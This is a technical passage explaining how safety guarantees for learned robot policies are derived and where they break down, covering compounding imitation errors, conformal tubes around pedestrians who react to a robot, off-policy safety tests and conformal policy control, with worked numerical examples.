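Counting exact agreements is useless for a steering angle, because a learner almost never reproduces a real number exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n noiseless examples and still have an exact-match error rate of 100%. The share ρ is then 1, so the argument for counting runs gives no protection, and safety depends on how small errors grow.

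In their construction, the demonstrations do not show how to correct one kind of error. Suppose x is a machine's sideways error, and the expert keeps it at exactly zero. After the learner has copied everything the demonstrations do show, a small x changes at each step by a factor of

1.5 + a on machine 1
a − 0.875 on machine 2

where a is the learner's response to x. The expert for machine 1 uses a = −1.5, and the expert for machine 2 uses a = 0.875, so either expert would remove the error in one step. The demonstrations look the same on both machines, and the learner does not know which one it has. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes the factor 1.19 in size on both. A small error then grows 31-fold in 20 steps.

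Without control, the error would shrink over time on both machines. On machine 1, a second variable pulls x back towards zero, but copying the expert cancels that pull.

The full theorem extends this example to nonlinear systems and covers learners whose action depends smoothly on the current state, apart from noise that is the same in every state. For any such learner, there is a stable system on which its error in use is at least of order 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling. This factor is 132 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T for every method that learns only from demonstrations.

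The first result need not hold for a learner outside this class. A learner that alternates between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875 removes the error within two steps on either machine. More varied demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out enough, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to T. In the two-machine example, one expert label at a state where x is not zero would identify the right response, and DAgger collects such labels.

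In simulations of their construction, behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damps their effects. These systems are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no such growth in the walking task, which also has continuous actions.

The table compares the bounds. Each step has a cost of at most 1, except in the last row, where ε measures the size of the error in a continuous action.

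| What is known about the learner | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|
| Error rate ε on the expert's states | at most εT² |
| Error rate ε on its own states, and one mistake adds at most u | at most uεT |
| Matches all n demonstrations, with the expert among M deterministic policies | at most T · ln(M/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Small error ε on the expert's states, continuous actions, smooth response to the current state | can be of order 1.05^T · ε, up to a ceiling |

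### Robot policies in 2026

Most current robot policies use action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again. Zhang and others (2025) proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the robot and its surroundings damp every small error at a fixed rate. Goyal tested this condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026).

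Goyal added a small error to one action, usually about as large as the trained policy's own errors, and measured how far the robot then drifted from an undisturbed run. The robot either carried out the rest of its chunk of actions without new observations or chose a new action at every step. For most states, the error's growth rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the remaining states, errors grew more often than they shrank during a chunk, and choosing a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

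For human demonstrations of three tasks, the median growth rates correspond to a modest increase in error of 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Most of the growth came early, so extending these rates to a long run would overstate the final error. But the results give little support for assuming that a robot will damp its own errors, and a certificate based on the expert's states needs some such assumption to cover the states the learner reaches.

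Chunking may also help because it makes a policy act on older observations. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old succeeded at least as often as one that used chunks. Older observations help partly because they contain less of the policy's own recent error. Human actions were also easier to predict from the view ten steps earlier than from the current one, possibly because people react with a delay.

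Goyal recommends training policies to recover from disturbed states, which is also the purpose of DAgger's labels. In a further experiment, a model was trained to recognise states in which errors grow. From camera images and the robot's joint readings, it could identify where an error would grow during a chunk, but it was worse at predicting whether the policy would correct the error if given a new observation.

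## Robot planners among people who react to them

An imitation learner's mistakes change which states it visits. A robot that shares a street or a corridor with people also changes how those people move, because they react to it. Any certificate for the robot's plan depends on a forecast of their movements, and a new plan can make that forecast less accurate.

Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 0.8 m from a pedestrian. It forecasts the pedestrian's path and surrounds the forecast with a tube of radius r. The planner keeps the robot at least 0.8 + r metres from the forecast position at every step, so the robot is safe as long as the pedestrian stays inside the tube. Split conformal prediction can set r from recorded runs, scoring each run by the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions at any step. Because each run gives only one score, correlation between the steps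 of a run does not invalidate the method.

Calibrating a tube around pedestrians' forecast paths using past runs works if pedestrians ignore the robot. If they react, the tube's width affects the robot's plan, which in turn affects the paths used to calibrate the tube. With a wide tube, the robot waits by the wall and people walk almost exactly as forecast. The error scores are small, so recalibration gives a narrow tube. The robot then drives close to people, who step aside and leave the tube. A tester cannot correct for this by reweighting the old runs by policy ratios, because the old planner had zero probability of choosing the new plan.

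### A margin for the change of plan

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into episodes. In each episode, the robot carries out one fixed plan many times, and the planner then computes a new radius and plan. The first radius must be safe without any data, so it is usually large.

The new radius comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. If the alteration can raise any score by at most M, and the threshold q covers 90% of the original data, then q + M covers at least 90% of the altered data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues put the change of plan in the adversary's place. They compare the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under the old plan and the new one, and assume two limits:

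- If no control input changes by more than u, the pedestrian's position at any step changes by at most βu.
- If the radius changes by one metre, no control input changes by more than L.

Changing the radius from r to r′ can therefore raise any pedestrian's score by at most κ|r′ − r|, where κ = βL. The new tube is wide enough if

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

For a shrinking tube, |r′ − r| is r − r′. The smallest radius that satisfies the inequality then follows in two steps:

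r′ = q + κ(r − r′)
r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With r = 2, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.3/1.25 = 1.04 m. The tube has shrunk by 0.96 m, which can raise a score by at most 0.24 m, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04 m, which equals the new radius.

The planner can then certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that the next plan is safe in at least a share 1 − α of runs. To get this confidence, it adds Hoeffding's width to 1 − α and sets q to that quantile of the scores, which is higher than usual. For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, q is roughly the 94th percentile. The new plan depends on the calibration data, but this requires no further correction, because the limit on the change in scores holds for every pedestrian and every plan at once.

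The table follows an example in which people react as strongly as κ = 0.25 allows. If the planner uses a tube of radius r, covering 90% of pedestrians requires a radius of 1.3 − 0.25r. The example omits sampling error.

| Episode | Radius used, no margin | Radius needed | Radius used, with margin | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
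| 2 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Without the margin, the radius also approaches 1.04 m, but the tube is 30 cm too narrow in episode 1. If people did not react, the needed radius would stay at 0.8 m, and the rule with the margin would give 1.04, 0.85 and 0.81 m. The planner would then be more cautious than necessary for a few episodes.

### Why κ has to be small

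The formula for a shrinking tube works for any κ. The difficulty comes when recalibration shows that the tube is too narrow. If q is larger than r, the same inequality gives

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ)

For r = 1 and q = 1.3, the new radius is 1.4 m at κ = 0.25 and 4 m at κ = 0.9. At κ = 1 no radius is large enough, because each extra metre of tube could change people's behaviour enough to require another metre. The update rule therefore assumes that κ is below 1.

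In a separate theorem, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider convergence to a radius r* that, when used, is exactly the radius needed, such as 1.04 m in the table. They show that each episode multiplies the radius's distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. One κ in the numerator comes from people's reactions and the other from the margin. The factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. If the sampling error in q never exceeds 5 cm, the radius ends up within 20 cm of r* for κ = 0.25 and within 50 cm for κ = 0.3.

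This condition is stricter than necessary, because the factor 2κ/(1 − κ) applies only to growing tubes. With an exact q, a tube that is too narrow reaches or overshoots r* in a single episode. After that it can only shrink towards r*, and each episode multiplies the remaining distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. The safety certificate doesn't depend on convergence, because a radius that keeps changing can still be valid in every episode.

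### Tube coverage and collisions

In the paper's main simulation, a car drives to a goal past a pedestrian and must stay at least 0.8 m away. The forecast has the pedestrian walking straight ahead at a constant speed, but the pedestrian also moves away from the car, at up to twice the normal walking speed when the two are very close. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage. With the margin, tube coverage and the share of safe runs both stayed at the required level throughout. When the planner recalibrated without a margin, tube coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes. When it calibrated only once, tube coverage stayed near zero.

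Coverage can be near zero without the car hitting anyone. A collision requires the pedestrian to leave the tube towards the car, and this pedestrian runs away from it. Someone who steps two metres back from the kerb is badly forecast but in no danger. The car still loses its certificate, which relied on the pedestrian staying inside the tube to rule out dangerous departures along with harmless ones.

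A second study used simulated quadcopters, with 200 runs per episode and κ = 0.6, which is too large for the convergence theorem to apply. Every method, including those without a margin, was safe in every run because the other quadcopters avoided collisions themselves. The study therefore cannot show that the margin prevents accidents. Even with no failures in 200 runs, the failure rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

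### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate without a margin and look for a point where further rounds no longer change the distribution or the safety distances. Each round starts with a distribution of joint movements. Conformal prediction turns it into a set of safety distances, and driving with those distances produces the next distribution. One bound limits how strongly the distances respond to the distribution, and another limits how strongly the distribution responds to the distances. If the product of these bounds is below 1, the rounds converge to a single stable distribution. To damp fluctuations, the planner adjusts each distance only part of the way to its newly calibrated value.

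The guarantee applies only at the stable distribution, not during the rounds that lead to it. The first round uses a planner that makes no allowance for forecast errors and that collided in 43% of test runs with two vehicles, a rate that is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that cross a shared space and predict one another's movements with a neural network. A prediction is a miss if its region does not contain the vehicle's true position, and a run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The target miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

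| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Misses | Success | Collisions, three vehicles | Misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

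The same fault made one-time calibration too cautious with two vehicles, where its regions were so large that some runs ended in deadlock. It also made the method too optimistic with three vehicles. Its regions then missed four times as often as they should have, though only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision.

Repeated calibration without retraining met its stopping rule after four rounds in the three-vehicle test, though its miss rate was slightly above the target. When Binny and Dixit ran it for longer, the regions began to change again. A developer who stops the first time the regions hold steady could therefore certify a planner before they have settled.

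### Controllers that respond during a run

The planner in the 2025 paper fixes all its control inputs before the run starts. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) extends the method to controllers that respond to the current state. These controllers use an approximate model of the robot. A safety filter picks the action closest to the desired one that keeps the robot away from danger, with a margin r for errors in the model. The margin affects how the robot moves, and its movements affect how large the model's errors are, so the circular dependence arises even when nobody else is present.

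One of the paper's examples shows how badly a single calibration can fail. Let x be a robot's distance from a staircase. The model predicts that an input u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the robot always moves the opposite way from the prediction. The calibration runs start at distances between 0 and 1, last two seconds, and use the constant input −0.3, which drives the robot away from the stairs, so every run is safe. The margin that covers the model error in 90% of these runs is 1.34.

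With this margin and the paper's settings, the filter applies an input of at least 0.84, which is meant to push the robot away from the stairs. The real robot instead moves towards the stairs and reaches them within 1.2 seconds in every run. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start. Repeating the calibration with larger margins would increase the error, because the filter would push harder in the wrong direction. Each unit of margin adds at least two units of error, so κ is at least 2. The growth formula then has no solution, and the method does not issue a certificate.

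In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, a target of 90% and κ = 0.3, the margin from a single calibration covered the model error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating without allowing for the change of controller raised coverage to 87.2%, and the full method raised it to 99.8%. All three kept the robot safe in every run. The filter assumes that the model error always points straight at the obstacle, so an error larger than the margin is often harmless. The single calibration did well on a pendulum test that earlier researchers had designed for one-time calibration.

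### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data whose distribution may change in any way. It needs no κ and no model of how people react. After each step, it adjusts the miss rate α_t that it uses to set the next tube:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and widens the tube, and each success narrows it a little. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

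average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT)

The right-hand side is small because α_t cannot drift far. Once α_t reaches 0, the tube covers everything and misses stop, and once it reaches 1, the tube is empty and every step is a miss. With a target of 10%, a starting value of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 1.9 percentage points of the target. This bound follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of events, including one in which people react to the robot.

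But the average miss rate does not limit when the misses occur. Suppose a robot updates its tube ten times a second, and α_t starts at 0. A pedestrian stands still at a kerb for 18 seconds. The forecast is right each time, so 180 successes raise α_t to 0.9, and the tube shrinks until it covers only a tenth of the errors in the calibration data. The pedestrian then runs into the road faster than anyone in those data. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.045, so it takes 20 misses in a row to return it to 0. The miss rate over the 20 seconds is exactly 10%, but all the misses fall in the two seconds when the pedestrian is in the road.

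Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the controller. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar point about AdaptNC, a newer method that adapts the scores as well as the threshold. A long-run average may be enough for a robot that only slows down after a bad forecast, but it is a poor basis for certifying that the next crossing is safe.

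### Finding the sensitivity constant

The certificate for the next plan depends on κ, which the calibration scores do not measure because they all come from one plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β that uses limits on how strongly each party responds to the other in a single step. These limits compound over a run. Suppose a robot plans in steps of 0.1 seconds, a pedestrian changes speed by at most 1 m/s per metre of change in the gap between them, and the planner changes the robot's speed by at most 0.5 m/s per metre of radius. The formula then gives the following values.

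| Length of the plan | β | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 seconds | 11 | 5.7 |
| 5 seconds | 582 | 291 |

κ is already far above 1 at two seconds. Real pedestrians are unlikely to react this strongly, and the paper acknowledges that the formula can be much too cautious even for moderate horizons. The paper suggests instead estimating the constants from the steepest change seen between plans on a grid of radii. If the estimate is too low with probability at most δ_β, the confidence falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β.

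Measuring how people react to a narrow tube, however, requires driving with one before any certificate covers it. The engineer who needed a Lipschitz constant before the first safe trial had the same problem. A simulator avoids the danger, but its designers decide how strongly its pedestrians react. In the first version of the paper, κ was sometimes above 1 in the car simulation, and the researchers used an estimate of κ as a tuning parameter. Good coverage under those conditions is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it.

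The constant L may also fail to exist. It exists if the planning problem is convex and has a single well-behaved solution, but keeping clear of a person is not a convex constraint, since the robot can pass on either side. When the tube shrinks from 1.05 m to 1.04 m, the best plan may switch from passing behind the pedestrian to passing in front. The plan then jumps, and no finite L can bound the change. A slower version of the method still needs β but avoids L by computing the plan for each candidate radius and measuring how far it differs from the old plan.

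Among robots, the constants are easier to obtain because engineers know how each robot's controller works. In one of Cherenson and Panagou's simulations, six drones of two types carry a load together. Each type has a margin for the difference between the commanded and actual lifting force. From the control rules and limits on the force errors, they derived upper bounds on the sensitivities of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. They then simulated pairs of missions with identical disturbances but different margins, and every measured sensitivity was below these bounds.

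Drones that carry a load together make related errors, so their scores are not independent. The method therefore computes one score per mission for each type of robot. If one of five robots is allowed to fail, for example, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' scores. Five hundred missions count as 500 data points, however many robots take part.

After five rounds, the light drones' margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, while the heavy drones' margin had fallen only to 1.48. The margins covered the errors in 99.9% of the light drones' missions and 96.1% of the heavy drones' missions, against a target of 90%. If no new margins satisfy the conditions, the robots return to the initial ones, which must therefore be safe. The same fallback would suit a street robot whose κ is too large, but the robot would have to keep the widest tube.

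### One certificate per episode

Each episode has a chance δ of a false certificate. With δ = 0.05 and a tight bound, twenty episodes produce one false certificate on average. Covering all twenty at once with 95% confidence requires δ = 0.0025 for each. With 1,000 runs, this smaller δ only moves q from about the 94th percentile to about the 95th or 96th.

The allowed failure rate is harder to reduce. At α = 0.1, a valid certificate permits 100 unsafe runs in an episode of 1,000, which is too many near real pedestrians. To reach α = 0.001 with 95% confidence, the formula for the higher rank needs about 1.5 million runs per episode. Cherenson and Panagou choose the rank from the exact binomial distribution instead, which needs only 2,995 runs, the same number as the zero-failure rule. For α = 0.1 and 500 runs, their threshold is the 462nd smallest score, while the formula gives the 478th. But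 with the smallest sample that works, the threshold is the largest score, so one startled pedestrian can determine the width of the tube.

The certificate also requires people to react to the same plan in the same way from one episode to the next. If they learn that the robot always gives way, they may begin to step in front of it. The margin would not cover this change in behaviour, because it is proportional to the change of plan and is therefore zero once the radius has settled. Recalibration would reveal the new behaviour, but only after an episode in which the certificate was false.

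## Certifying a new policy with data from an old one

A street robot's old runs may contain no example of its new policy's behavior, and people may react to that behavior in new ways. Old data are more useful if the old policy took each of the new policy's actions at least occasionally, and if an action has the same effects whichever policy chose it. A developer can then estimate the new policy's failure rate before running it by giving some old results more weight than others.

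### Importance weighting

Let π_old(a|x) and π_new(a|x) be the probabilities with which the two policies take action a in situation x. If p(x) is the probability of the situation and r(x, a) is the chance that the action leads to a failure, the new policy's failure rate is

Σ p(x) · π_new(a|x) · r(x, a)
= Σ p(x) · π_old(a|x) · [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] · r(x, a)

The second line is an average over the old policy's data, with each result multiplied by the ratio in brackets, its importance weight. For a run of several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The probability of the run also contains factors for how the surroundings respond, but these are the same under both policies and cancel. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that an agent can calculate exactly how a new policy would change its own choices, even though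 it cannot predict how the surroundings will respond.

The drawback is that the weights can be large. Suppose the old policy turns left or right with equal probability at each of 10 steps, and the new policy turns left 75% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 for a left turn and 0.5 for a right turn, so a run of ten left turns has a weight of 1.5^10, or about 58. Hoeffding's width is proportional to the range of the results, so it is 58 times as large as it would be with the same number of the new policy's own runs. A tester needs 58², or about 3,300, times as much data to get the same width. For a width of 0.039, that means 3.3 million runs instead of 1,000.

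Hoeffding's bound is pessimistic here because most of the weights are small. The average squared weight is 1.25^10, or 9.3. If failures are unrelated to the weights, 1,000 old runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 107 runs of the new policy would.

But failures may be concentrated in runs that are more common under the new policy. The robot turns left ten times in a row in one in 1,024 runs under the old policy and in 5.6% of runs under the new one. If it fails in exactly those runs, there is a 38% chance that 1,000 old runs include none of them, and the weighted estimate is then zero. When no failures are observed, a tester can get a valid limit on the new policy's failure rate by multiplying the zero-failure rule's limit by the largest possible weight. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.3% for the old policy and 17% for the new one.

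Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, use a version with smaller weights, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. In the example, a reward at the third step has a weight of at most 3.4. They also warn that if nobody recorded the old action probabilities, estimating them from the data can introduce bias and lead to more safety violations.

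### Candidate selection and the safety test

In 2015, Thomas and others combined such estimates with confidence bounds in a method they called high-confidence policy improvement. In 2019 they published a more general framework, Seldonian algorithms. The user sets a constraint, such as that the chance of harm must be at most 5%, and the algorithm returns a new solution only if the data show with confidence 1 − δ that it meets the constraint. Chandak and colleagues use a version that requires the new policy to perform at least as well as the current one.

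1. The algorithm splits the recorded runs into a training set and a test set.
2. It searches for a candidate policy using only the training set, and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its performance.
3. On the test set, it computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the current policy, each with an error probability of δ/2.
4. It adopts the candidate if the lower bound is above the upper bound. Otherwise it keeps the current policy.

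The steps within a run may depend on one another, but the runs must be independent. The candidate policy must also be independent of the test runs, because a search that used them would tend to find a policy whose bound is high by luck.

Reusing the test set for later candidates increases the overall chance of error, as repeated looks at the data do. The errors are also related because every candidate is tested on the same runs. If those runs happen to include few accidents on wet floors, any candidate that drives faster on wet floors can look safer than it is.

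Dividing δ among a planned number of tests solves this if the developer learns only that each candidate failed and stops at the first one that passes, but not if the developer studies the test runs and designs the next candidate around them. Even a developer who does not study the runs creates a dependence by continuing after a success, because the first test determines which policy collects the next training data. Chandak and colleagues reuse test data anyway to get narrower intervals. They acknowledge that this introduces error, which in their simulations was small compared with the error from ignoring changes in the environment.

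### An environment that drifts

Importance weighting corrects for a change of policy but not for a change in the environment. For example, a patient's response to insulin varies over time, so a dose that worked last month may be wrong next month. Unless this drift is limited, past data cannot support conclusions about the future.

Limiting how fast the environment changes is not enough in practice. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the transition probabilities from any state shift by at most 0.001 in total between runs. In the worst case, a policy's performance can change by about 10 points from one run to the next, on a scale from −100 to 100. Chandak and colleagues instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which they model as a sum of waves of different lengths.

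Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weighting to estimate how a candidate policy would have done in each past run, fits a trend to these estimates, and extends it to a future run. It gets its confidence interval from the wild bootstrap, which measures how far each estimate lies from the trend, flips the sign of each error at random, adds the errors back to the trend, and makes a new forecast. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. The errors may differ in size from run to run, as they do when different policies collected the data. The runs must still be independent, and the interval reaches its stated coverage only as the number of runs grows without limit.

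One test used a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the original one, against a target of 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

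The method that assumed a stationary environment did worst when the drift was slow. When the drift was fast, its estimates varied so much that they seldom met the confidence requirement for changing the policy. When the drift was slow, the old data looked consistent, so the method adopted policies that were already out of date. SPIN's violation rate slightly exceeded the target in two settings, which its theorem allows because the coverage guarantee is only asymptotic. The rate also stayed near 5% in a diabetes simulator, where performance did not exactly follow the kind of trend SPIN assumes.

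SPIN does not cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot. It also requires that the agent's actions not cause the drift, which excludes settings where people change their behaviour in response to the agent.

### Feedback covariate shift

Splitting the data keeps the candidate independent of the test runs, but it leaves too little for training when data are scarce. A protein engineer may have only a hundred measured proteins and need all of them to train a model that predicts how brightly a protein glows. The engineer uses the model to design a new protein and wants an interval for its brightness. The new protein depends on the training data, so the new and measured proteins are not exchangeable.

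Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, use the term feedback covariate shift for cases where the distribution of the input x changes in a way that depends on the earlier data, while the distribution of the outcome y for a given x stays the same. They extend conformal prediction to these cases by weighting each point's score.

The weights come from imagining all n + 1 points, including the designed one, in a shuffled pile. If point i was the designed one, the other n points were the training data. A model trained on those n points would have led to the design xᵢ with some probability density, q₋ᵢ(xᵢ). If the original inputs were independent draws from a density p, the probability of the pile with i as the designed point is proportional to

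q₋ᵢ(xᵢ) · ∏_{j≠i} p(xⱼ) · ∏ P(yⱼ|xⱼ)

Dividing by the product of all the p(xⱼ) and P(yⱼ|xⱼ), which is the same for every i, cancels the unknown relation between protein and brightness, P(y|x), and leaves the weight q₋ᵢ(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ). The result is an importance weight, but it uses a different model for each point. Since the new protein's brightness is unknown, the method tries each possible value and keeps those whose score lies within the weighted 90% quantile.

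The experiments used a complete set of measurements for 8,192 related fluorescent proteins, so the true brightness of every design was known. With training sets of 96 to 384 proteins and a target of 90%, coverage for blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. They were still often useless, because with 96 training proteins and an aggressive search for brightness, many contained the whole range of measured values.

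With more data, the engineer can split them and calibrate on proteins that the model never saw. The model is then fixed during calibration, so ordinary importance weights are enough. Fannjiang and colleagues did this for proteins in the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with 10,000 calibration points, and coverage was very close to 90%. In the most aggressive setting, however, more than 17% of the designs got an infinite interval. In the basic weighted method, this happens when the new point has more than 10% of the total weight. If the 10,000 calibration weights average 1, this requires the design to be over 1,100 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one.

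*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to many rounds, where each choice depends on all earlier results. Its general theorem covers data with any joint density f. The weight of point i is the total of f over all orders of the data in which i comes last, divided by the total over all orders. Twenty points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the weights are impractical to compute directly. Computing them also requires f, and anyone who knew f could calculate the chances of the next outcome without any calibration data.

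The theorem is useful when the unknown parts of f cancel. If an agent chooses each input and the outcomes follow a fixed law, the factors P(y|x) are the same in every ordering of the data, so they cancel and leave only the agent's choice probabilities. Prinster and colleagues report that methods derived this way maintained coverage in simulated protein design and active learning, in which a model chooses its own training data, while earlier methods did not.

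### Choosing the policy with the calibration data

These intervals are valid for a policy that the engineer fixed before looking at the calibration data. An engineer who computes them for many policies and then deploys the most aggressive one that looks safe loses the guarantee. The choice favours policies whose risk the data understate, a problem that also arises when a developer picks the best of many versions on the same test data. The weights are also wrong, because the engineer might have chosen a different policy if one calibration point had been replaced.

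Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others published in 2024, makes a choice of this kind valid in a simpler setting. It chooses a setting λ, such as the size of a prediction set, to keep the expected loss at or below α. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration point i and no loss exceeds B, it picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the largest possible loss on the next case. With 99 points, α = 0.1 and a loss of 1 for each miss, the rule allows nine misses, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction.

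The proof requires that raising the threshold λ never increases the loss. This fails, for example, when the loss is the share of false claims in a chatbot's answer. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence score of 0.9 and two true claims with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. If all three are kept, the share is one third. Raising λ removes the true claims first, so the share rises to one half and then to 1, before dropping to zero when no claims are left.

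Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safest setting and move towards riskier ones, stopping as soon as the average loss, including B, exceeds α. Every setting safer than the chosen one has then also passed. This rule alone does not guarantee the target loss, and they construct three loss curves for which its expected loss is 1.5 times the target. Their guarantee adds a term for how much the chosen setting changes when one data point replaces another, multiplied by how steeply the loss can change.

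### Capping the new policy

Conformal policy control applies this search to the policy itself. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and a new policy π₁, which a developer may have optimised in any way. A cap β limits how much more often the agent may take an action than it did under π₀:

π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) )

The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A low enough cap gives the safe policy, and a high enough one gives the new policy.

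Suppose the delivery robot chooses among three routes, and the developer does not know that their collision rates are 1%, 5% and 30%. The safe policy takes these routes on 90%, 9% and 1% of trips. The new policy, trained for speed, takes them on 10%, 30% and 60%. The table shows five caps, and its last column gives the estimate the method would typically compute from 1,000 trips under the safe policy.

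| Cap β | Share of trips on each route | True collision rate | Largest weight | Estimate with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (safe policy) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 1.7% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 50%, 45%, 5% | 4.3% | 5 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 25%, 67.5%, 7.5% | 5.9% | 7.5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 9.2% | 20 | 11.0% |
| 60 (new policy) | 10%, 30%, 60% | 19.6% | 60 | 24.2% |

For each cap, the method computes the importance weight wᵢ of every recorded trip and the largest weight w_max that the next trip could have. If ℓᵢ is the loss on trip i, the estimate is

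(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

The search starts at the lowest cap and raises it, stopping before the estimate first exceeds α. With a target of 5%, it accepts β = 1 and rejects β = 3. The allowance for the next trip also limits how far the policy can move from the old one. Without a cap, a weight of 60 under the new policy would alone add 5.7 percentage points to the estimate, so even 1,000 trips without a collision could not justify that policy.

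The robot can use rejection sampling to act under the capped policy. It draws a route from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), and otherwise draws again. At β = 1, it accepts the first route whenever it draws it, the second 30% of the time and the third one time in 60. On average it needs five draws per trip. This works even for a language model with too many possible outputs to list, because each decision needs only the drawn output's probabilities under the two policies. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some draws takes fewer attempts.

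Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration point replaces another. If this change is 1%, a target of 5% becomes a guarantee of about 6%. The proof uses the shuffled pile again. A rule that could see the next trip's result would keep the risk at or below α, and the real rule always chooses a cap at least as low, because it assumes the worst result and the largest weight. Its cap still varies with which point it cannot see, and the last term covers this variation.

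The term does not require the losses to be smooth. Prinster and colleagues show that changing the cap by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. A developer can check this because it is a property of the agent's own policy rather than of an unknown environment.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which again require a sum over all orderings of the data. In practice, the method treats all past data as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample. A sample can miss the largest weight, so the experiments test an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

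### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The first experiment tested the generalised risk control but not the policy cap. It used answers to medical questions from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. A second model split the answers into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those left. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the share of false claims, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, was at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, and often many more.

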